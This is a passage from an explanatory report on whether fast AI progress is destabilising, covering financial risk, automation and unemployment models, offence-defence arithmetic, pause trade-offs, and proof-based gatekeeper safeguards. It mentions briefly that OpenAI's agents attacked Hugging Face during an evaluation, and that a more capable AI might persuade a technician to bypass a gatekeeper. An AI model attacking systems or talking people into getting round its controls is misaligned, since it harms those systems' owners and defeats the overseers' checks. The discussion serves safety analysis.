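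Fast progress can also cause losses, but they fall on different investors. In early 2026, fear that AI would make existing products obsolete drove down the shares of software companies. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) reports that investors then tried to withdraw large sums from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, if the funds had lent heavily to software and AI firms. Many funds came close to the limits they set on withdrawals, though markets as a whole remained orderly. Better chips could also make existing data centres obsolete before their owners have paid for them. Lagarde's letter gives competition from a cheaper open-source model as a possible trigger for a fall. In that case, the companies that had borrowed most would lose income even as AI advanced.

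The financial risk therefore comes from progress that is faster or slower than expected, which does not support the claim that fast progress itself is the danger. Fast progress may have created the high expectations in the first place, but slowing down now would not necessarily make the financial system safer. A sudden government halt to frontier training could set off the losses by cutting the revenues that companies need to repay their debts. A slowdown announced well in advance would probably do less damage.

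In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, urged central banks to make sure that "the next technology surprise does not become a test of financial stability". Some precautions work whether AI exceeds or falls short of expectations. The ECB wants investment funds to match their withdrawal terms to how quickly they can sell their assets, and money market funds to hold more cash or easily sold assets. It is also considering limits on how much hedge funds can borrow.

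## How the speed of automation affects jobs and incomes

When AI takes over someone's work, that person can often find another job, but the search takes time and they still have to pay rent while they look. A country can usually absorb job losses that are small and steady. Faster automation might leave too many people looking for work at once, and the jobs that remain might pay less.

### The same job losses over two years or ten

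Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *The Ins and Outs of Long-Term Unemployment*, describe unemployment as a pool that people enter when they lose their jobs and leave when they find new ones. In the simplest version, a share *s* of employed people lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find one. If *u* is the share of the workforce out of work, then *s*(1 − *u*) flows in and *fu* flows out. Unemployment settles where the two are equal, which gives

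*u* = *s*/(*s* + *f*).

Suppose *s* is 1% and *f* is 24%, so unemployment is 4%. The figure for *f* is realistic, as Petrosky-Nadeau (2026) puts the American rate at about 24% for workers aged 16 to 24 and 26% for those aged 25 to 54, down from about 28% for both before the pandemic. Now suppose AI displaces a further 20% of jobs at a steady pace.

| Extra displacement | Monthly job loss (*s*) | Monthly job finding (*f*) | Unemployment (*u*) |
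|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 24% | 4.0% |
| 20% of jobs over ten years | 1.17% | 24% | 4.6% |
| 20% of jobs over two years | 1.83% | 24% | 7.1% |
| 20% over two years, and work is harder to find | 1.83% | 15% | 10.9% |

If *f* stays at 24%, the two-year version raises unemployment about five times as much as the ten-year version, but for a fifth as long. The total extra time people spend out of work is almost the same in both, equivalent to about 6% of the workforce losing a year each. If *f* falls to 15%, that total more than doubles, to about 14% of the workforce. So whether faster automation adds to total unemployment, or only concentrates it in a shorter period, depends mostly on whether it makes jobs harder to find.

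Rapid automation could make it harder for people who lose their jobs to find new ones. People from the same occupation apply for the same vacancies, retraining courses have limited places, and people without wages spend less, so shops and restaurants hire fewer staff. But firms whose costs have fallen may expand and hire, which would raise the rate at which unemployed people find work.

Slow change also lets employers cut jobs without dismissing anyone. Suppose 5% of an occupation's workers retire or leave each year and nobody replaces them. Over ten years, these departures are more than enough to cut the occupation's jobs by 20%. Over two years, they cut jobs by just under 10%, so employers have to dismiss people to make the rest of the cut. Slow change still hurts the young people whom employers would otherwise have hired.

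The formula leaves out new jobs, wages and people who leave the workforce. AI does create some jobs. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that data centres have added 319,000 American construction jobs above the industry's trend since 2022. But a copywriter who loses her job can't quickly become an electrician. The unemployment rate can also fall while jobs are being lost. Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026) reports that the American rate dipped from 4.1% to 4.0% in November 2026 although employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the workforce shrank by almost 180,000.

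### Wages when automation outpaces investment

People who keep their jobs may earn less. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) warn that wages can fall even before AI can do everything people do, if automation outpaces the accumulation of capital, such as computers and factories. Their model divides work into tasks of differing complexity, and as technology improves, it automates increasingly complex tasks. If this happens slowly enough in the model, there is always enough work for people, and wages may rise forever.

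A much simpler model with invented numbers shows why speed matters. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines do and *k* the amount of capital per worker. Suppose customers spend the same amount on every task, and one worker or one unit of capital does the same amount of any task open to it. The wage is then

*w* = (*k*(1 − *a*)/*a*)^*a*.

More capital raises the wage, because cheap machine output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. In this example, automating more tasks lowers the wage, because workers crowd into the tasks that are left. Suppose *a* rises from 50% to 70%, while *k* starts at 3 and grows by 7% a year.

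| Stage | Capital per worker | Wage | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 3.0 | 1.73 | 3.5 |
| After automation over two years | 3.4 | 1.31 | 4.4 |
| After automation over ten years | 5.9 | 1.91 | 6.4 |

The fast transition cuts wages by 24%, even though output per worker rises by about a quarter, while the slow transition leaves wages 11% higher than at the start. If capital keeps growing at 7% after the fast transition, wages take about six more years to recover to their starting level, and by year ten they match those in the slow transition. In this example, faster automation therefore lowers wages for years but not permanently. Higher profits might attract more investment and shorten the dip.

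More investment would not stop wages from falling if machines could do every task. Korinek and Suh conclude that wages collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can perform and automation passes it. Employers would then pay a worker no more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Resources in fixed supply, such as land, could deepen the fall by slowing growth. But if AI also automates the work of raising productivity, workers and owners of capital may both gain.

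Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects much smaller effects. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) quotes his estimate that net job losses over the next five years will be "less than, say, 2-4%". If AI displaced 4% of jobs over five years, the formula would give an unemployment rate of only about 4.3%. However, his figure is net of new jobs, so the number of people who have to change jobs could be larger.

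In a 2025 paper on the economics of AI, Acemoglu estimates AI's economic effect from the share of tasks it affects and the cost it saves on each, both of which he considers limited. For example, if AI took over 5% of tasks and cut their cost by 15%, total costs would fall by only 0.75%. His estimate is a good reason to doubt that current AI will transform the economy in a few years, but it is much weaker evidence about a fast transition because it is based on current capabilities. If AI could soon do 40% of tasks at half the cost, the same calculation would give a 20% saving.

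### Taxes, debts and politics

Automation that moves income from workers to owners can reduce tax revenue if governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose a government takes 30% of wages and 20% of other income. If wages fall from 60% of national income to 50%, its revenue falls from 26% of national income to 25%. Output growth of 4% would make up the difference, and the wage example has much more growth than that. The budget is at greater risk if people lose their jobs before output grows, because benefit payments rise immediately.

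Workers received 52.8% of American national income between April and June 2026, the lowest share on record, Barr said in a November speech (Asianet Newsable, *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*). Their share was between 60% and 65% for decades after the Second World War. The decline started in 2001, so AI cannot have caused most of it.

Household debt is more sensitive to speed. Suppose every household can pay its mortgage for six months without a wage. The share of people who lose a job and are still looking after six months is 19% when *f* is 24%, and 38% when *f* is 15%. In the worst two-year case, where job losses are also more frequent, the number of people reaching six months without work each month is more than three times normal, compared with about a sixth above normal in the ten-year case. Lenders could absorb the smaller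 rise far more easily, so slow displacement is much less likely to harm the banks.

Central banks usually respond to high unemployment by cutting interest rates. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, has warned that the Fed might be unable to cut rates in response to unemployment caused by AI without risking higher inflation, Market Realist reports. Lower rates encourage spending, but they do not give employers a reason to hire people for work that AI does more cheaply.

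The link from job losses to political unrest is the least certain, and neither the job-flow formula nor the wage model covers it. Fast displacement would give many people the same grievance at the same time, but it would also put pressure on governments to act. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, wants governments to use revenue from AI to create jobs in areas such as care and education. Such programmes would take time to set up, so they too would work better in a slow transition.

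### What has happened to jobs so far

American unemployment is 4%, so AI has not caused mass joblessness. The most discussed evidence of harm concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how far language models could automate their tasks.

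Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two of the five groups most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). In data to July 2025, the gap was 15%. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

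The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. Young workers in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Employment in other jobs made up for much of this decline, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they compare only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the difference is about 18 percentage points, which falls to 9 after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees. Education may explain part of the gap, or the jobs that employ more graduates may simply be the ones AI does best. Exposed occupations had also followed a somewhat different path before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys.

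Remote work is the main rival explanation. New employees learn less from colleagues who are at home, and managers find it harder to supervise beginners remotely, so firms may prefer experienced staff. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Across occupations, the rankings for AI exposure and suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers rank near the top on both, and electricians near the bottom.

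Lambert and Schindler find that high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work, when considered separately, each predict a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they include both in the same calculation, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Temple University economist Joshua Mask also blames remote work and finds no consistent harm in AI-exposed occupations, according to the university's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026).

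When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, the 18-point difference fell only to 15 points. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Lambert and Schindler look at the mix of junior and senior people among new hires, in four countries and only up to 2025, whereas the payroll study counts everyone in a job. AI and remote work could both be partly responsible. If remote work is the larger cause, better supervision might repair much of the damage whatever happens to AI.

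New graduates offer another test of whether AI is affecting jobs, because they all look for work in the same few months. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment in June to August 2026 with that of earlier summers. They found no spike among graduates aged 22 to 25, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure did not rise significantly either.

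This result is compatible with a gap in exposed occupations, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a restaurant counts as employed. The household survey may also be too small to show a modest effect on such a narrow group. A Statistics Canada study that ran to August 2026 found that youth hiring fell more in jobs with little AI exposure (from 4% to 3.3%) than in those most open to replacement by AI (from 3.2% to 3%), according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

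People who are already unemployed may be more affected. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that American unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022 because people there take longer to find work, not because more of them are leaving their jobs. A Goldman Sachs study of more than 15,000 displaced workers, reported in Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026), similarly found that since 2025 those whom AI had probably displaced took about a month longer than others to find a job, and were about ten percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. Goldman had to guess which workers AI had displaced, because the survey it used does not ask whether AI was the reason.

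AI seems so far to be acting mainly on *f*, the term in the formula that matters most when displacement speeds up, but it is not the main reason that *f* has fallen. The rate at which Americans leave unemployment has declined since mid-2023. *Aggregate or Structural?*, by Borovičková and Macaluso, attributes at most about a third of that decline to people from occupations highly exposed to AI who normally have steady work, and roughly half to workers with little exposure. Retraining aimed at people displaced by AI would therefore leave most of the decline unaddressed.

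The newest evidence, from November, also suggests that employers are holding back on hiring. Irwin and Brown report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts, though high interest rates and the end of a hiring boom could explain part of the shortfall. Anthropic's economists interviewed staff at 58 American companies, two-thirds of which said they were hiring fewer people than they would without AI, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). Only two had put someone out of a job by automating a role. Nine had cut contractors, many of them abroad, where American statistics would not count the loss. All 58 were Anthropic's customers, so they are not typical firms.

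### What this can say about faster automation

All of these studies describe an economy in which most firms do not yet use AI. The US Census Bureau has asked firms a broader question about AI use since November 2025, and the share using it by that measure rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. Goldman Sachs, using the same survey, put the share at 25% by 1 December 2026. If it rose by half a percentage point a month, it would take a little over four more years to reach half. These figures also do not measure how much each firm uses AI, so a law firm that summarises emails with it counts the same as one that has stopped hiring junior lawyers because of it.

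Displacement is also far slower than in the illustration. Earlier in 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that replacement by AI was lowering American job growth by about 25,000 a month, while AI that helps workers was adding 9,000. Displacing 20% of the jobs in an economy of 150 million would mean 250,000 a month over ten years, or 1.25 million a month over two. Replacement is therefore running at about a tenth of the pace in the slow scenario and a fiftieth of the pace in the fast one, though the comparison is rough because Goldman's figure includes people whom firms never hired.

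Current data therefore cannot show how *f* would respond if displacement became much faster. Firms can make small cuts by leaving vacancies empty, but they have to dismiss people once cuts exceed normal turnover. The payroll records don't show how quickly those people would find work if many others were searching too. The data do show where to look first for signs of an acceleration, since it would probably affect young applicants and people already out of work before everyone else.

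Monthly job figures would quickly show losses on the scale of the two-year scenario, but working out their cause would take longer. The survey of displaced workers that Goldman used comes out every two years, so the whole transition could happen between two editions.

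## Objections that speed is not the source of danger

American unemployment is still only about 4% after four years of rapid improvement in AI models. Some critics conclude from this that fast progress in the laboratory does not mean fast change elsewhere. Others accept that change could be fast but doubt that slower progress would be safer, because it would also hold back defences or create dangers of its own.

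### Capability is not impact

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so they expect the economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve very quickly. They think both the risks and the benefits come mainly from AI in use. Narayanan gave the same forecast about economic effects in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

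The harm that mistakes can do limits how fast AI can be adopted. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly picking up diagnoses that doctors had made. Organisations also change slowly. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from it. Many people can also use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it featured in at most 3.5% of working hours.

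Software development is a good test, because programmers took up AI early. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of AI coding tool saved 180% more batches of changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. The number of new apps rose in four app marketplaces, but judging by ratings and downloads, people did not spend more time on them overall.

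The gap between the 180% rise in coding activity and the 30% rise in releases is partly due to how they were measured. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, coding activity rose by 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 30%. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

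Demirer and colleagues think human work holds back the later stages, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with equal weights, output is

*Y* = (½*x*^(−3) + ½*h*^(−3))^(−1/3),

where *x* is the code that AI helps to write and *h* is human review, both starting at 1. If *x* rises to 2.8 and *h* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if AI also doubled the amount of review, output could double. The objection therefore depends on people continuing to do the slow stages, and Demirer and colleagues expect better models to take over some of that work.

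Slow average adoption can also hide sudden local changes. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* argues that a technology usually becomes worth adopting at some threshold, and that productivity then rises quickly wherever people adopt it. Average national productivity could rise over thirty years even if the change in each occupation took only three years.

The objection is much weaker for security. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is slow. Their first essay explicitly leaves out military AI. A state project needs only one laboratory and one customer, and some of its work could advance without feedback from ordinary users. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts self-driving cars, which developers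 have had to test on real roads over two decades, with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human chess player after playing against itself for three hours. Some harm can also come before deployment, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

In cybersecurity, the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe on how quickly AI is adopted may increase the danger. A hospital has to change its routines before it can benefit from a defensive tool built on a new model, while a criminal can start using the same model immediately.

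### Whether progress supplies its own remedies

Slowing AI would also slow the tools that people use to defend themselves. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) turns this into a simple model, in which large organisations have the newest capabilities and use them for defence, while small organisations, including attackers, are *T* years behind. If capabilities grow by a fraction *g* each year, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability is

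(*s*/*o*)(1 + *g*)^*T*,

where *s* and *o* measure how readily science produces defensive and offensive technology. Faster growth raises the ratio even if *o* is much larger than *s*. This is the arithmetic of safety lag in reverse, because a fixed delay now holds back the attackers.

AI might weaken this advantage by giving small organisations a share *x* of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. The ratio then becomes

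(*s*/*o*) / (*x* + (1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T*).

Suppose defenders have the best closed models, attackers have open-weight models seven months behind, and *s* equals *o*. The table shows the defenders' advantage.

| Share of the newest capabilities that attackers already have (*x*) | Capability doubles every 8 months | Capability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
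| Half | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| All | None | None |

Faster progress helps defenders in the first two rows, but it helps much less once attackers can steal or rent half of the new capabilities. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, expects closed laboratories to extend their lead if progress is fast, which would help defenders who have access to those laboratories' AI systems. It also warns that fast progress leaves less time to detect misuse and respond. The model leaves this out because it treats a defensive capability as protection from the moment it exists, whereas a bank is safer only once it has installed the fix.

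Restricting what AI can do may also put defenders at a disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers made their models useless for finding software flaws, defenders would lose a tool while determined attackers trained their own. They point out in their later essay that fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software unusual inputs, have long been free to everyone and became a standard defensive tool. But they admit that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders eventually caught up, although attacks could do lasting harm to businesses before then.

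Slowing AI would also postpone economic growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much extinction risk a planner should accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends on *θ*, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If *θ* is above 1, even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount to well-being, so the planner accepts very little risk however fast the economy would grow. If *θ* is 1 or less, there is no such limit, and faster growth can justify much more risk. Lost growth is a stronger reason not to slow AI if the risk is a disruption from which people recover, rather than the extinction considered in this calculation.

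Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which avoids a single choice between speed and safety for all technology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a version that delays advanced AI and other risky technologies while investing in safety research, though it doubts that countries could easily coordinate this. It also explains why the delay should be limited. Each extra year of safety research eventually reduces risk by less than the risk that some other dangerous technology appears that year. For example, if advanced AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, each year of research removes a quarter of the remaining risk, and waiting adds one percentage point a year from other causes, then the first year of delay removes five points and the sixth removes 1.2. The seventh would remove only 0.9, less than the point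 added by waiting, so the best delay is six years.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Models that find software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Surveillance might stop a terrorist from making a pathogen, but it might also help a government crush its opponents. Even safety research can speed up AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say alignment work played a large part in making language models commercially usable.

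Protective work is easier to tell apart from dangerous work closer to the point of use. A repaired program or a system that screens DNA orders is of little use to an attacker, even if the AI that helped build it is dangerous. A government can therefore pay for repairs and screening without classifying all AI research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is still pessimistic about relying on defence, because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were five kinds of attack, and the defence against each independently had a 90% chance of being good enough, the chance that all five were good enough would be only 59%. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but each defence that works still removes a danger.

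### Whether slowing down is dangerous too

A pause in training might be followed by a sudden jump in capability. Suppose governments stop companies from training larger models for two years, but the companies keep buying chips to serve their customers. At the recent rates that Google DeepMind's researchers report, the companies would end the pause with about 14 times as much computing power as they started with (1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 times a year). People call this accumulated capacity a hardware overhang. Better algorithms could make it equivalent to about 127 times the starting amount. The first model trained after the pause might then be far more capable than any before it, and nobody would have had the chance to study the models in between.

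AI would be no more advanced after the pause than it would have been without one, but the progress would come in a single step. The size of that step depends on how much companies invest while they wait. If they held their spending steady, cheaper hardware would give them only 2.25 times as much computing power after two years. A long pause might also discourage them from funding research into better algorithms.

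Governments could prevent the jump by lifting the limit gradually. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more. People learn about a technology by using it and also by waiting, for example because some side effects take time to appear. Using it more widely is risky if the step can't be reversed, while waiting delays the benefits.

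The value of a pause depends on what people learn or build during it. Suppose a technology is equally likely to bring benefits worth 10 a year or harm worth 8 a year, over five years, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Introducing it now is worth 5 on average (½ × 50 − ½ × 40). If waiting a year would reveal which kind it is, waiting is worth 20 (½ × 40), because society can then use it only if it is good. If waiting would reveal nothing, it is worth 4 (½ × 40 − ½ × 32), less than introducing the technology now.

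Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adjustable speed limit gives the best worst-case result even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. Of the rules with this guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But their model has only one company and one regulator, which can enforce the limit. No regulator has that power over AI developers in every country, so a careful company or country that slows down might only let a less careful one take the lead.

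It might also gain very little time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) derives a formula for how long a milestone takes if the resources behind AI grow exponentially and a constant share of them goes into research. If the date is *t* at full effort and *t*′ at reduced effort, then

e^(*γt*′) − 1 = *M*(e^(*γt*) − 1),

where *γ* reflects how fast the resources grow and *M* is 2 if the research share halves and progress is proportional to research. If resources grow 2.5 times a year, a milestone two years away arrives eight months late. Even a distant milestone arrives only about nine months late, because the growing resources soon make up for the smaller share. Noahpinion considers the stronger measure of halving the rate of progress itself and finds that this too would delay a runaway improvement in AI by only a few years, from 2028 to 2030 in one example. Two years would still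 be enough to finish a safeguard that takes 18 months to build. It would not be enough for safety research that nobody yet knows how to do.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes three assumptions that he says politicians and companies must make if they want to drop safety rules to win the AI race: that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation badly, and that winning without rules makes a country safer. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety for speed may soon lose its lead and have no safeguards either. Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, although much of the research he cites for this concerns environmental regulation. He also argues that rivals who race without rules soon give each other's enemies dangerous capabilities.

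Abiri's point about short leads also limits what a country can achieve by holding back. If a rival is only a few months behind, the country loses little by spending a few months on safety tests, but it also can't keep a dangerous capability out of the world by declining to build it. An exception is when the rival mostly copies the leader, because a slower leader would then slow the rival too. Short leads could also matter more if progress sped up. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* suggests that the first company with a fully self-improving model might be only a month or two ahead of its competitors. If capability doubled every month, two months would be a fourfold lead. Abiri makes a good case that countries can adopt safety rules without losing much ground, but a required month of testing would set a country back far less than a two-year halt.

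### Four test cases

If AI advanced fast but everyone got each new model on the same day, neither of two rival states would pull ahead, so neither would have the usual reason for a preventive war. But a hospital that takes two weeks to install security fixes could still be at risk if attackers suddenly needed only hours to exploit the flaw that a published fix reveals. Having the same model as the attackers would not make its two-week routine safe. The hospital could have rebuilt that routine if the change had taken ten years, so the danger here comes from the rate of progress. The same is true for workers if AI displaces them faster than they can find other jobs.

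Suppose a government spends fifteen years secretly developing AI that can find its rival's submarines. Progress is slow, but the rival can't prepare for or negotiate over something it doesn't know about. By the time it finds out, the balance of power may already have collapsed. The danger comes from surprise and from only one side having the technology. Slowing AI down further would not remove that danger, and a limit on open development might push more work into secrecy. Inspections could help if they found the project early enough.

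A sudden defensive breakthrough can reduce danger or increase it. If a company released a tool that safely repaired most software flaws within a day, hospitals would be better protected, however sudden the advance. But if one nuclear state were suddenly about to complete a missile shield, its rival might fear losing the ability to retaliate and consider attacking first. Both advances are sudden, but only the shield, which only one state has, takes away another's protection. If both states had working shields, neither could disarm the other in this way, although conventional war between them might become more likely.

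Without safeguards, AI's capabilities make it dangerous even when progress is slow. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would be no safer if it arrived in 2050 and governments still did not require companies to screen DNA orders. Social media is a milder, real example. Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulators were slow to act on the algorithms that choose what people see, partly because the harms are hard to prove. They add that slow regulation is a problem even if AI adoption does not speed up.

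The strongest claim consistent with these cases is that fast progress is destabilising when it increases the demands on safeguards faster than people can strengthen them, and the resulting harm spreads or is hard to reverse. New capabilities can arrive more often than new safeguards without meeting this condition because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, existing restrictions may already cover a new capability, or its developer may hold it back until better controls are ready. Slowing down helps if people use the time to strengthen safeguards and rivals do not use it to get ahead. Cybersecurity fits this claim best. Preventive war fits less well because two states that advance equally fast may have no shift in power to fight over.

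## Proving that an AI system stays within limits

A safeguard that developers have to redesign for each new model can easily fall behind when models improve quickly. A safeguard that worked regardless of how capable the AI was would avoid this problem. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building such safeguards from mathematical proofs.

Supporters of this approach argue that testing cannot give enough assurance, because testers can miss a serious flaw. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and advances in engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% a decade. Better steel and regular inspections presumably helped too, but it is hard to imagine engineers reaching that figure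 by trial and error alone.

### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings that predicts what could happen after each action. The specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI system meets the specification in that world model, by proving either that failure is impossible or that its probability is below some limit. Such a guarantee holds only if the world behaves as the model predicts.

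In the paper's notation, *π* is the rule the AI uses to choose actions and *m* is the world model. The specification assigns each pair of *π* and *m* a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a collision. The verifier calculates or bounds that number, and the system passes if the result is in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide the range, ideally by collective deliberation.

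They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (levels 0–7) | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
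| Verifier (levels 0–10) | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every case if it ran for ever | A proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, where a search that stops after a finite time at least gives a measure of how much it has left uncovered. Not every component has to be at the top of its scale. A machine that makes DNA needs a specification that rules out certain pathogens, which is far narrower than one that covers everything people might want. A developer can also model a car's sensors strictly and its passengers loosely. World models at level 4, which simplify the laws of physics in a provably sound way, are still hard to build, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

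### How a gatekeeper works

A gatekeeper is a component that lets an AI system's proposed action through only if the verifier can show that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper uses the world model to work out everything that could follow from the action and checks that every possible outcome is acceptable.

When the gatekeeper refuses an action, it needs a fallback, which is a simple controller that can bring the system to a safe state. Just switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. Engineers already use this arrangement, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to the Simplex architecture. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller with a verified one that takes over when safety is threatened. The gatekeeper must therefore refuse any action from which the fallback could not recover, even if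 its immediate result would be safe.

### An example with one number

Suppose an AI controls the temperature of a chemical tank, and *x* is the number of degrees above or below the target. The specification is that *x* must stay between −10 and 10. Each minute the AI proposes an amount of heating or cooling, *u*. The world model is

*x*′ = 0.9*x* + *u* + *w*,

where *x*′ is the value a minute later and *w* is a disturbance, such as a draught, of at most 0.5 in either direction. Left alone, the tank loses a tenth of its distance from the target each minute.

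The gatekeeper allows *u* only if *x*′ stays within the limits for every possible *w*, which means that 0.9*x* + *u* must be between −9.5 and 9.5. The fallback is to do nothing, so *u* = 0. At *x* = 9, the gatekeeper would respond like this:

| Proposed *u* | Range of possible *x*′ | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 9.0 to 10.0 | Allow |
| 2 | 9.6 to 10.6 | Refuse and use 0 instead, giving 7.6 to 8.6 |
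| −17 | −9.4 to −8.4 | Allow |

To prove that the tank stays safe for ever, it is enough to show that the fallback works from every permitted temperature. If *x* is between −10 and 10, then 0.9*x* is between −9 and 9, and doing nothing leaves *x*′ between −9.5 and 9.5. So whether the gatekeeper allows an action or refuses it, the next temperature is within the limits, and the same argument applies every minute after that.

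The proof does not depend on how the AI chooses *u*, so the tank's owner could install a far more capable AI, or even a hostile one, without needing a new proof. For this one requirement, the safety lag would be zero. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers could also save money by reusing specifications and verification methods for each new system instead of paying for a full set of tests every time. But the proof assumes that the AI can affect the tank only through *u*. A more capable AI might persuade a technician, whom the world model does not include, to bypass the gatekeeper.

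The last row of the table shows a gap in the specification. Cooling the tank by about 18 degrees in a minute might crack it, but the specification mentions only the temperature, so the gatekeeper allows it.

### When the world model is wrong

Suppose a faulty valve makes the disturbance as large as 1.5. If *x* is 10, the fallback can leave the tank at 9 + 1.5 = 10.5, which is outside the limits. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about *w* is false. Actions that the gatekeeper allows can take the tank even further outside the limits. For example, *u* = 1.4 at *x* = 9 could take it to 11.

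Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong while the system is running. In the example, the gatekeeper can calculate each disturbance after it happens. If *x* is 4 and *u* is 1, the next reading should be between 4.1 and 5.1. A reading of 6.1 would reveal a disturbance of 1.5 while the tank was still safe, and the gatekeeper could switch to a stronger fallback, *u* = −0.9*x*. *x*′ would then equal the disturbance, well within the limits, provided the equipment is powerful enough. Monitoring gives no such warning if the first large disturbance comes when *x* is already near 10.

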